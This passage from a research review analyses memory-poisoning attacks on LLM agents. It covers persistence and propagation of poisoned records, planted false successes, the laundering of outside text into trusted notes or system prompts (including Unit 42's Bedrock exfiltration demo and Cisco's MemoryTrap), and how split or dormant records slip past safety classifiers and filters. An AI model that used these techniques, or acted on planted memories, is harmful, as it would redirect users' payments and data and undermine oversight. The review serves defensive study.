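With b = 5, c = 1 and r = 0.6, each session adds an average of 5 clean records and 0.6 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the store approaches 0.6 / 5.6, or about 11%. Without propagation, r is zero and the one poisoned record becomes an ever smaller share of the store.

| Sessions | Persistence only | With propagation |
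|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 0.20% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 8.8% |
| Limit | 0% | 10.7% |

The number of poisoned records in the last column grows without limit, from 1 at the start to 121 after 200 sessions. Their share levels off because clean records keep arriving. The share rises only while new records contain a larger proportion of poison than the store does. At the starting share of 0.4%, that requires r above about 2%.

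An r of 0.6 is probably high for most agents. Suppose an agent saved one new poisoned record each time it did what the attacker wanted, and none otherwise. We could then use the later-task reach for unoptimised text in *MemoryDojo*, 8% to 21%, as r, and the limit would be 1.5% to 4%. This is a rough estimate, because poison can affect what an agent saves even if the attack isn't completed, and an agent can complete the attack without saving anything.

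Deduplication, which means refusing or merging records that match existing ones, acts on c. If an agent keeps reading the same page and extracting the same sentence, the first save adds a record and the rest add nothing. The store then follows the persistence column. Propagation is harder to stop this way because the new records can state different facts. For example, notes saying that the March, April and May invoices went to the attacker's address are three different facts, so deduplication would not merge them. Mem0 can skip duplicate facts when it saves, yet 22% of its sessions that retrieved poison retrieved some that later sessions had written.

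The model treats r as fixed, but r depends on competition for the top k places, because a poisoned record can produce another only if the agent retrieves it. As clean records on the same subject build up, r should fall. If poisoned notes on that subject build up faster, they can displace the correct record about the billing office from the top k, and r may rise. The poisoned share of the whole store is a poor measure of either effect. An agent with a store that is 2% poisoned could retrieve five false notes out of five whenever the user mentions an invoice, and none when the user asks about travel.

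### The dispute over self-reinforcement

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent's normal learning process can entrench an attack, because the planted text leads the agent back to the attacker's page and makes it save the text again. (This is Xianglin Yang, not the David Yang of *MemoryDojo*.) The paper's tests used Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In each test, a series of bait tasks first brought the agent to the page, and 20 unrelated tasks followed.

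Some of the agents had a sliding window, a memory that keeps the most recent text and discards the oldest. After three rounds of bait tasks, new text had pushed ordinary prompt injections out of the window. The self-reinforcing version stayed in every round because it had the agent reread the attacker's page as it worked, which reinfected the memory from outside. The result therefore depends on the page staying online and the agent being free to visit it, and a single old record would not have lasted in the same way.

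Other agents had a searchable store of 3,000 entries and went through 300 rounds of bait tasks. They ended up with about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When they retrieved 50 records for a later task, about 23 were poisoned. These counts measure accumulation directly, but most or all of it could have come from the 300 visits the experimenters arranged, because the counts don't separate those copies from any the agents added by returning on their own.

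Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that the attack on a searchable store needs the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, so simple deduplication would defeat it. They also point out that the tests used agents the researchers had built themselves instead of established memory systems.

The two papers support much of this objection. The experiment used 300 rounds of exposure and produced about 240 saved copies, so "hundreds" is accurate. It doesn't show that hundreds are needed, however, because Yang, He and colleagues report no test of the searchable store with fewer rounds. Their paper does describe a medical assistant and a shopping agent that a single exposure compromised, but these are case studies without success rates. The objection also doesn't apply to the sliding window, where three rounds were enough and the agent didn't have to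 build up a large stock of copies.

Deduplication would probably weaken the attack, although neither paper tests this. The version of the attack for searchable stores varies the text around the planted instruction so that it matches more kinds of queries. A check for identical records could therefore miss some copies that a check for similar meaning would catch.

Another result in *Zombie Agents* weakens its broader claim at least as much. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent saved its history word for word. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent saved reflections on its experience instead, and to between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues reply that 15% is still a serious vulnerability, which is fair for an attack that can run commands. But the high rates came from the simplest kind of memory, and many agents rewrite what they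 save.

The number of records retrieved also matters, because retrieving 50 leaves room for many that are barely relevant to the task. The systems in *MemoryDojo* mostly retrieve 5 to 20, so the 23 copies might not have the same effect there.

In the deep-research study, STORM retrieved one page for 16 related questions. A user who researches one topic over several weeks could plausibly expose an agent to the same poisoned page a dozen times. Nothing in these studies suggests that an agent would read it hundreds of times in normal use.

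Torres and colleagues also tested single-message attacks, using 16 scenarios in which an email or calendar invitation contained a false claim or instruction. They ran the scenarios on five agent designs with four language models, five times each. The agents began with memories of a simulated working week. They stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and the average activation rate, meaning how often a later request led the agent to behave as the attacker wanted, was about 60%.

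This shows that poison can persist and that an attack can work without hundreds of copies. The experiment didn't test accumulation, because the researchers reset the memory for each scenario and made only one later request. That request closely matched the subject of the planted text, while *Zombie Agents* used unrelated tasks. Unrelated tasks are a much harder test for a store that retrieves by similarity, and they give an attacker good reason to want many varied copies. The invoice email doesn't need many copies because it only has to be retrieved when the user sends an invoice.

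Torres and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they planted a standard prompt injection from an existing benchmark. The agents saved it about as often as the tailored messages, but it changed later behaviour in at most 17% of cases, mainly because the agents rarely retrieved it. A saved record can persist for a long time without any effect if it matches no later request.

### Records of past successes

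Torres and colleagues found ExpeL the hardest agent to mislead, with activation rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores accounts of past attempts at tasks, and the researchers think it treats these as examples to consider rather than as established facts. An attacker can exploit that design by planting false examples.

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted poisoned examples in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. When DataInterpreter judges a task successful, it saves the request and the steps it took. It later retrieves similar successes and uses them as demonstrations. A poisoned record describes an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a data check or sending files to an outside server, as something that worked. It contains no command and makes no claim about the user.

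The test store held 110 records, 10 of them poisoned. The agent searched it by keyword and by embedding, took up to three records from each search and combined the results. Over 12 ordinary data-analysis requests, it retrieved 48 records, 23 of them poisoned, so poisoned records made up 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved. Using both searches helped the attacker because a poisoned record had to rank highly in only one of them.

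The small test makes this look more general than it may be. Srivastava and He wrote both the poisoned records and the 12 requests, and the records and requests cover many of the same subjects, such as data cleaning and validation. Their attacker also has more power than one who can only get an agent to read text, because the agent runs code from a document and that code builds the poisoned store. The tests by Dash and colleagues are closer to the weaker attacker's position, since the invented successes had to get through an agent's normal saving process.

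The agent's rule for saving gives this attack an obvious route to propagation. For a request q and the steps R taken to complete it, a task that the agent judges successful changes the store M to

M ∪ {(q, R)}.

Suppose the agent retrieves a poisoned example that skips validation, copies the shortcut and finishes without an error. It may judge the task successful partly because the check that would have failed never ran. The agent then saves its unsafe steps as a successful example, and in later tasks it can imitate either the original poisoned example or the new one.

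Srivastava and He describe this cycle but didn't run it. They loaded the store once and counted what the agent retrieved, without measuring how often it then copied a shortcut or saved a new record. Their 48% is therefore evidence that planted successes can be retrieved repeatedly in later work. Whether they would also accumulate depends on how often the agent imitates them and how reliably it recognises a failed task.

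## How outside text comes to be trusted as the agent's own knowledge

In the invoice example, the office assistant reads a claim in a stranger's email in session 3. It reads the same claim again in session 9, this time in its own notes about the user, which gives it much better reason to act on the claim. A language model receives its context as one run of text, so it can tell where a claim came from only by the claim's wording and the part of the context it appears in, and ordinary memory processing can change both.

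| Step | What the assistant now has | What this still says about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | A message claiming that the user wants invoices sent to a certain address | The sender, the date and the tool that fetched it |
| Extracting a fact | "The user wants invoices sent to this address" | Nothing, and the wording points to the user |
| Summarising the session | "The user asked for a summary of unread mail and wants invoices sent to this address" | It implies that the user said both things |
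| Merging with older notes | "The client's billing office takes invoices by email, at this address" | Nothing, and a correct fact now vouches for the false one |
| Reloading in a later session | The same words inside the system prompt | Their position suggests that the user or the builder wrote them |

Few agents do all of this to one record, but one step can be enough for an agent to trust outside text as its own knowledge. A note saying an unknown sender had made the claim would be about as easy to retrieve and would give the assistant a reason to ask before sending anything.

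### Extraction into a fact

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a claim's source when a model turns a conversation into short stored facts. They distinguish a claim's truth from its authority, which is what it permits an agent to do. Something the user said can justify an action. A trusted source can establish a fact without showing what the user wants, as when a calendar tool reports a free slot that nobody has asked to book. An unendorsed claim, like the one in the invoice email, may stay in the notes as background but can't justify a protected action without the user's approval.

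Write Π(ℓ) for the uses that a source with authority label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) for the uses that the stored record m implies. The record has gained false authority when

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ),

which means that it implies at least one use its source doesn't permit. The email permits the assistant to mention the claim or ask about it. "The user wants invoices sent to this address" also implies that the assistant may send them there. The test applies to true claims as well as false ones.

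Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, while in the other a tool, a third party or the assistant states it and the user never adopts it. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five adapted from existing memory systems, with each of seven recent models. False authority appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average it affected 17.8% of the claims the user had not made, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

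The 17.8% average looks low because the models discarded most of these claims. Of the 26.0% they kept, about 68% (17.8 / 26.0) gained false authority. The one combination with no failures kept none of its 350 claims.

Extraction can preserve the source, though. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of cases ended in false authority. Also requiring them to record who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it reduced this to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims as before. Another model judged the records, so the exact rates depend on its judgments, but the difference is large.

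Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a record without its source and a task that called for using that record. The models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. The rate was 16.9% in a complete pipeline, where the claim could also be lost during writing or not be retrieved.

### Summaries

Summarising outside text can weaken an attack but also hide where the text came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, compared raw records with rewritten ones on cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Raw records of the outside text led to the unauthorised action every time, compared with 8.3% of the time after the small model Qwen2.5-3B had condensed the text into a memory. Yet 99.0% of the condensed records presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

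Xu and colleagues conclude that a low immediate success rate doesn't make such a record safe. That is reasonable, but they didn't show that the records which failed at first did harm later. Their models were small and old, and the prompt asked for helpful memories but not for sources. Filtering the finished summaries for signs of an outside source didn't change the success rate in any of the four settings they tried, because the summaries no longer contained those signs.

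Compaction raises the same problem within a single long task. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that compaction inherently loses track of where text came from, because the summariser has to process the whole context and merges it together, whereas a memory feature at least selects what to store. The results from Zhan and colleagues suggest that instructions could preserve more information about origin than this implies, although they tested extracting single claims, not compressing a whole context.

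In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often compaction creates false authority without an attack. Two small open-weight models worked on synthetic office and coding tasks, while a separate ledger recorded what they were allowed to do. On fresh test tasks, their summaries contained a permission that contradicted the ledger in 0.1% and 1.3% of cases, and an unsupported restriction in 1.2% and 2.4%. These rates are lower bounds because the reviewers read only summaries that an automatic check had flagged.

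In one of Chu's examples, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still reported it as approved. The model instance that continued the task had only the summary, and it made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, it made the change in none of the runs. Across 120 runs with false permissions, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. In a later set of 48 runs, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11.

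### Merging with trusted notes

Idan Habler of Cisco calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering", and he told Help Net Security that it is incredibly hard to trace. In the invoice example, the assistant might already have a correct note that the client's billing office takes invoices by email. If an update adds the attacker's address to that note, a user who checks it may recognise the correct part and accept the rest.

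Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, show how an agent can come to trust outside text as its own knowledge without an attacker. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing database lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The database can't grant permissions, but the model updating the agent's notes merges the database's category into the stored permission. A later order for refreshments looks legitimate.

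They tested seven models as memory writers on purchasing, security and finance cases. Each model wrote notes in two ways. In one, it wrote them once, from the full history. In the other, it updated them block by block,

Mₜ = W(Mₜ₋₁, Bₜ),

where W is the writer, Mₜ₋₁ the existing notes and Bₜ the new block of messages. This has the same form as the update U in *MemoryDojo*. A second model then received only the finished notes and a request. The table shows how often it carried out a request that the full history didn't authorise.

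| Form of the notes | Written once from the full history | Updated block by block |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Structured records | 0.8% | 27.7% |

An incremental writer never rereads the old messages, so it carries an early mistake forward. The structured records did worst under this method. They included identifiers for their sources, but the writers still misread what those sources had the authority to permit.

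False permissions formed for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. This rate is far higher than Chu's, probably mainly because Cerruti and colleagues filled their histories with outdated statements and advice from people without authority. Their rate therefore describes difficult cases. Once a false permission was in the notes, the acting models followed it in 99.0% of trials. Those models had no other evidence about the case, and the researchers had chosen them because they followed correct notes without error.

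### Reloading as instructions

A record carries more authority if the software puts it in the system prompt, beside the developer's standing instructions. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When a session ends, Bedrock's memory feature has a model summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions. It stores the summary and adds it to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to a year.

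In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden text. The assistant answered normally, but the summary of the session included the attacker's instructions. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the details to an outside server, with no visible sign. The default summary prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation.

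Unit 42 describes this as a general weakness of language models, not a vulnerability in Bedrock. Its test used the default prompts and left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional protection, switched off. Amazon told Unit 42 that turning on the protection against prompt attacks is effective, and Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this particular attack. The test shows that the attack can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells a product for blocking such attacks.

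In MemoryTrap, Cisco's attack on Claude Code, a package that the user had agreed to install wrote directly to the agent's memory files, with no summarising step. According to Cisco, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the system prompt, and the model treated them as written by the user. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each response with a set phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended a source file that the user would share with the rest of the project, and gave no warning.

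Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user and any script running as that user as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This position is defensible when an attacker can already run code, but less convincing when an agent saves text from an email by itself, because the user never approved anything. Cisco says that Anthropic's fix significantly reduces the problem, but it doesn't report how often Claude follows poisoned notes after the change.

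When Dash and colleagues compared Hermes and OpenClaw, saved poison took effect more often in Hermes. The position of the notes could explain this, but so could the lack of a retrieval step, because software that always loads its notes doesn't need to retrieve them. This makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

### The trust laundering chain

In *The Misattribution Gap*, from May 2026, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe the route from outside text to trusted knowledge as a trust laundering chain:

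1. Write: the attacker uploads a document, and the safety filters pass it.
2. Store: the system saves it without a label of origin, on equal terms with legitimate documents.
3. Retrieve: in later sessions the document matches the agents' queries and enters their context.
4. Comply: an agent treats it as policy and does what it asks.

The store never recorded the document's origin, so that information is missing even if nobody rewords the text. The attacker needs permission to upload to the organisation's store, which the sender of the invoice email doesn't have. The email can get into the store only if the assistant writes it there.

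Ahad and colleagues tested the chain with 70 documents in the style of official policies, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Each document was meant to make agents include an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, that the rules barred from reports. One agent retrieved policies, another summarised the obligations in them and a third wrote the report. All three searched a shared store that also held 90 ordinary documents, with k = 3. They ran this pipeline on five open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

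On the main model, gpt-oss-20b, a planted document raised the share of outputs containing the identifier by an average of 69 percentage points. This average excludes five documents that had no effect, and including them would lower it to 64 points. The other four models had averages between 51 and 64 points. For 59 of the 65 effective documents, gpt-oss-20b cited the document as an authority in its written reasoning before it complied.

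### What the safety classifiers flagged

The pipeline included four safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or harmful. Each classifier checked the document when it entered the store and when each of the three agents retrieved it, then checked the final report.

| Classifier | Flagged on entry | Flagged at the three retrievals | Flagged final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
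| AprielGuard | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 0%, 0%, 4.5% | 30% |

AprielGuard's result is the most striking, because its training covered memory poisoning. The abstract's claim of zero detections by all four classifiers contradicts the paper's own results, where the percentages work out to 14 flags from LlamaGuard 3 and 34 from WildGuard, in 1,360 checks altogether. The paper's count of 54 documents that passed every classifier at every point is also too high, because WildGuard flagged 21 final reports, which leaves at most 49.

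The flags would have given only partial protection. WildGuard would have stopped 10 of the 70 documents on entry, and a flag on the final report comes after the agents have used the document. Ahad and colleagues don't say how often LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard flag clean reports, so the poison may not have caused some of the later flags.

A small comparison suggests that the official style helped the documents pass. The researchers stripped five of them down to bare commands and checked them on entry. WildGuard flagged four of the five. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged one each, so the evidence for those two classifiers rests on a single document.

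### Twenty sessions

Ahad and colleagues followed 14 of the documents over 20 sessions with four of the models, making 56 combinations. They chose documents with a strong immediate effect, and the system saved the agents' outputs to the store after each session. If aₜ is the share of outputs that contain the prohibited identifier in session t, their safety ratio is

S(t) = (1 − aₜ) / (1 − a₀).

It compares the share of outputs that are still safe with the share that were safe at the start, when the planted document was already in the store.

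| Session | With the planted document | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.185 | about 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |

The ratio compares the share of safe outputs in each session with the share in session 0, so it starts at 1 however much harm the document does in that first session. This makes the decline look more gradual than it was. If 70% of outputs contain the identifier in session 0, 30% are safe. A ratio of 0.193 in session 5 then means that about 6% are safe (0.30 × 0.193). The harmful share has risen from 70% to 94%, so most of the harm was already present in session 0.

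Write-backs may account for some of the rise in the ratio before session 5. The agents kept saving outputs for another 15 sessions, but the ratio barely moved. The original document was still in the store and matched the same kinds of query, which is enough to explain a steady effect. Ahad and colleagues conclude that the attack reaches full effect as soon as one agent retrieves the document.

However, poisoned records could have kept accumulating despite the flat line. In 36 of the 56 combinations, every output contained the identifier by session 5, so the measure could not rise any further, and the researchers didn't count the poisoned records. The experiment is good evidence that one document can keep its influence for 20 sessions, but only weak evidence of how far its contents spread through the store.

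The measured attack success rate also depends on the detection method. An automatic text search for the prohibited field gave an overall rate of 19.5%. Adding a judge model, which also counted outputs that expressed the identifier in other words, raised it to 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues regard the lower figure as conservative, but most of the successes in the higher figure depend on the judge model's interpretation.

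The models were small by 2026 standards. Nearly all the tests used one agent framework, LangGraph, with one type of store, though four of five documents also worked in a brief trial with another framework, AutoGen. The researchers selected documents for plausibility, and gpt-oss-20b, the model most affected, had generated many of them. An attacker who knew less about the organisation might do worse.

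Ahad and colleagues then test a retrieval monitor, an attribution method and origin labels saved with each document. They acknowledge that the labels can fail when an agent summarises a document. If the agent saves its summary of a document marked as external, the new record is labelled internal, even if it repeats the planted policy.

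## Why filters that judge one message at a time miss accumulated harm

A per-message filter judges one message, document or record without the others that the agent will combine it with. The classifiers that passed the policy-styled documents work this way, and so does a detector that scans each incoming email for prompt injection. The case against relying on such filters has two premises:

1. The filter sees one text when it decides.
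2. Some harm depends on several texts that the agent reads together, or on a task that comes up later.

If both are true, a filter can judge every message correctly and still admit the harm.

Suppose one record contains an instruction for the office assistant to send invoices to the newest contact in a client's file, and another adds the attacker to that file as a contact. The first record is harmless if the newest contact is genuine, and the second is harmless if the assistant sends invoices to the billing office. An assistant that reads both sends the invoice to the attacker. This is joint harm, which arises only when an agent reads several individually plausible records together.

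Let H(S, q) be 1 if reading the set of records S during task q leads to harm, and 0 otherwise. Two records m₁ and m₂ cause joint harm if

H({m₁}, q) = H({m₂}, q) = 0 for every task q, but

H({m₁, m₂}, q) = 1 for at least one task.

A dormant record m is harmless in ordinary tasks, where H({m}, q) = 0, and harmful only in a particular kind of task, where H({m}, q) = 1. A per-message filter computes a function g(m) that depends only on m, not on other records or the later task q. When two records are harmful only in combination, the filter can prevent that harm only by blocking a record that is harmless alone.

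### How far the premises hold

Many filters have access to some context beyond the text they are judging. A write-time check, which runs before the agent saves a record, can compare the new record with those already in the store. If two fragments of an attack are already there, the check may detect the third. But it has no access to fragments that arrive later or to the task that will combine them, so it still judges each record on incomplete information.

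The second premise fits harm that several messages cause together better than it fits dormant records. A record can lie unused for months and still openly state a harmful purpose, such as copying an outsider on every end-of-month report. A filter can flag that record before any report is sent, because the problem is already visible in the text.

Filters also miss records for a reason unrelated to accumulation. In the invoice email, one false sentence causes all the harm, and a filter may pass it because it has no information about where the user wants invoices sent. Checking more messages would help only if one of them contradicted the claim.

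The argument fails for openly malicious single records, because a filter can detect the harm from the text alone. *MemIncept*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, says this leaves attackers with a dilemma, since injections that work are often visibly malicious and those that look benign often have less effect. Its proposed attack uses a set of benign-looking queries that work together. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists a similar attack, MemCollusion, which assembles individually innocuous fragments. Attackers would have little reason to split attacks this way if filters never caught single records.

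### MemPoison's three levels

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument its most detailed test, using a benchmark of 1,227 cases at three levels. In 353 cases, a single record states the false fact or instruction outright. In 253, the attacker spreads it over several plausible records, and in the other 621, plants a dormant record. The poison arrives through user input, tool results or messages from other agents. When the relevant task comes up, the system retrieves the three records that share the most words with the request, and the model gives one short answer.

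Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models, ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without a defence, between 55% (GPT-4o) and 67% (GPT-5) of answers matched what the attacker wanted. This share, which they call the behavioural corruption rate, averaged 45% for single records, 52% for joint harm and 77% for dormant records. The rate may be highest for dormant records because they usually name the task they are meant for, so they rank highly when that task arises.

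An automatic word-matching rule scored the benchmark answers behind these rates. In a sample that two people also labelled, the rule found all 193 answers that both called poisoned, but it also labelled as poisoned 63 that both called ambiguous. The rates therefore probably include a fair number of ambiguous answers. The benchmark's 1,227 cases are variations on 373 scenarios, but weighting the scenarios equally leaves the main pattern unchanged.

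The third feature is case selection. Reviewers kept only cases whose planted text looked benign, and most of those they rejected were single records that were too explicit or unrealistic. The single-record level therefore leaves out many of the attacks that filters would catch most easily. Joint cases needed the most repair because their fragments often failed to produce the intended effect together, a problem attackers would presumably also have.

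### What each defence stopped

The next table shows the average corruption rate at each level and the share of tasks the agents completed correctly when nobody had planted poison.

| Defence | Single record | Joint harm | Dormant | Clean tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Check for conflict with trusted records | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Language model as judge | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
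| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 13% | 30% | 35% | 93% |
| Erase suspicious parts, then recheck | 11% | 30% | 36% | 93% |
| Judge several altered copies | 9% | 31% | 38% | 93% |
| Input moderation | 15% | 32% | 40% | 94% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93% |
| Novelty filter | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94% |
| Filter for improbable text | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61% |
| Improbability and novelty together | 21% | 28% | 37% | 93% |
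| Source weighting at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| Conflict check, novelty filter and source weighting | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

The conflict check removed 89% of the corruption from single records, but only 56% from joint harm and 64% from dormant records, as the argument predicts. Its scoring rule explains much of the difference. A new record gets up to 0.45 points for sharing words with a trusted record, 0.35 for changing a detail such as an email address, and 0.20 for announcing a change. The check rejects any record that scores above 0.58. A fragment that neither changes such a detail nor announces a change can score at most 0.45, so the check always admits it.

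The language-model judge does not follow the pattern. It removed 73% of the corruption from single records and 75% from dormant ones, but only 57% from joint harm. It processed each candidate record with a summary of the existing store and no information about later tasks. This suggests, as does the end-of-month example, that a filter that interprets content can recognise many dormant records in advance. The argument that filters judging one message at a time miss accumulated harm is stronger for joint harm.

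Some of the success against joint harm may be luck. Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds so that a filter would keep about 85% of clean records in a calibration set. Suppose a filter couldn't tell fragments from clean records at all. It would still block 15% of them, and an attack that needs three fragments would get all of them through with probability

0.85³ ≈ 0.61,

assuming independent decisions. The filter would stop 39% of such attacks without recognising any. For attacks with two fragments, the figure would be 28%. Five of the filters in the table (PromptGuard, the erasing filter, the one that judges altered copies, input moderation and memory sanitisation) removed between 39% and 42% of the corruption from joint harm. The match may be a coincidence, since the filters may not have kept exactly 85% of the records in the main test. Still, these results are weak evidence that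 the filters recognised fragments as part of an attack.

The same calculation shows a weakness of joint attacks, which fail if any necessary fragment is missing. The novelty filter and source weighting did little against single records but removed more than 60% of the corruption from joint harm. Across the write-time defences, the search also missed at least one fragment in 39% of joint cases even though the store contained them all. When the search did return every fragment, they moved the answer towards the attacker's target 84% of the time.

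Larger memory stores make it even harder to retrieve the fragments together. Gao and colleagues tested Mem0 with embedding search and increased the history from 50 records to 500. Corruption from joint harm fell from 38% to 8% with GPT-5 and from 31% to 12% with Qwen3-32B. Corruption from dormant records fell proportionally less, from about 50% to about 30% with both models. When the system combined embedding and keyword search, joint harm still succeeded about 40% of the time at 500 records.

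### The cost to benign records

The share of clean tasks completed correctly hardly changed under most defences in the table, but this doesn't show whether the conflict check and the novelty filter would block legitimate records. Both automatically admitted the agent's clean starting records, and the clean runs contained no others, so the filters had nothing to reject. In use, they may block many legitimate updates. The conflict check is especially likely to, because a client's real change of address shares words with the old record, changes an email address and announces a change.

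The conflict check also compared new records with a set that the researchers knew to be clean, which a working agent may not have. If the false invoice preference were already among the trusted records, the check could reject the user's correction.

The filter for improbable text had to judge the starting records. It blocks text that a language model predicts poorly, including many ordinary web addresses and configuration settings. The agents' accuracy on clean tasks fell to 61%, while corruption from single records rose slightly.

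Gao and colleagues separately tested the extreme case, a control that rejected every new record. Corruption fell to 3.7%, but the agents got only 2.2% of tasks right when the task depended on a legitimate update. They didn't report the same test for the other filters, so the benchmark shows how much poison each one stops but not how much legitimate new information it blocks.

### Measuring whether two records work together

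To see whether joint harm really comes from the combination, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved set and ran the task again. Write r for the answer with all the records, r₋ᵢ for the answer without record i, and r₋ᵢⱼ for the answer without records i and j. The function d gives the drop in how well the answer matches the attacker's target. The effect of one record is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ),

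and the interaction between two is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ).

A harmless example shows what this measures. One note says that the team lunch is the day after the board meeting, and another says that the board meeting is on 12 May. A user asks for the date of the lunch, and the answer scores 1 if it is 13 May and 0 otherwise. Without either note, the assistant can't answer, so Δᵢ and Δⱼ are both 1. Removing both notes also costs 1, since the score can't fall below 0. Then

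Ωᵢⱼ = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

| How the notes relate | Δᵢ | Δⱼ | Both removed | Ωᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half of the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A positive value means that the records depend on each other, and a negative one means that they duplicate each other.

For the joint cases in *MemPoison*, removing both fragments lowered the match with the attacker's target by 0.478 on average, and the average interaction, Ω, was 0.176. If every case had depended fully on both fragments, removing either one would have lowered the match as much as removing both, and Ω would have averaged 0.478. The measured value is about 37% of that.

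So the fragments do cause harm together, but they depend on each other less than the definition of joint harm suggests. In some cases, one fragment may have caused most of the harm, perhaps the one containing the attacker's address. A filter that recognised that fragment could stop the attack without seeing the rest. We can't tell from the averages how often this happened. The word-matching score may also make the result less clear, because an answer can get a partial score for sharing some words with the target.

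### Many attempts and many false alarms

Even an accurate filter becomes less reliable as attempts accumulate. If it misses a share p of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02 and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

| Attempts | Chance that a filter with a 2% miss rate admits at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
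| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

To keep the chance of at least one attack getting through in 50 attempts below 5%, the filter would have to miss no more than about one attack in 1,000. A single miss matters for an agent with a store because the admitted record can stay there for months.

The calculation relies on the strong assumption that attempts are independent. Fifty copies of one email are not, because a deterministic filter gives the same result for the same text every time. Fifty rewordings may not be independent either, since they may share the feature that the filter detects or misses. The calculation therefore fits many different attacks better than one persistent attacker.

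A deterministic filter gives the same result when it screens an unchanged record again at retrieval, unless its other inputs have changed. The classifiers that admitted the policy-styled documents rarely flagged them at retrieval either. A second check can help if, for example, the filter is different or receives new information about the current task.

A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but blocks more clean records. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 new records a week, two of them poisoned, and its filter catches 98% of poisoned records while flagging 5% of clean ones. The filter will flag about 50 clean records and two poisoned ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false. At the 15% loss of clean records that Gao and colleagues allowed in calibration, it would flag about 150 clean records. Someone would have to review them, or the agent would lose about one in seven clean records.

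Safety and usefulness may not trade off at a steady rate. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) varied how readily agents save and retrieve records across 11 models and two benchmarks. Usefulness and risk changed nonlinearly with the amount the agents saved, so equal changes in strictness could have very different effects. At retrieval, usefulness and risk were coupled, so limiting an agent's exposure to poisoned records also tends to limit the help it gets from its other records.

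### Harm that appears later

Delay is a problem for monitoring as well as for filtering. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a check covering a single turn can't observe both when the text is planted and the harm that follows. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks in which a planted memory stays inactive and re-emerges in a later conversation.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague now at the University of Regina examined the timing in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague describes the work in an article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. The last two could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

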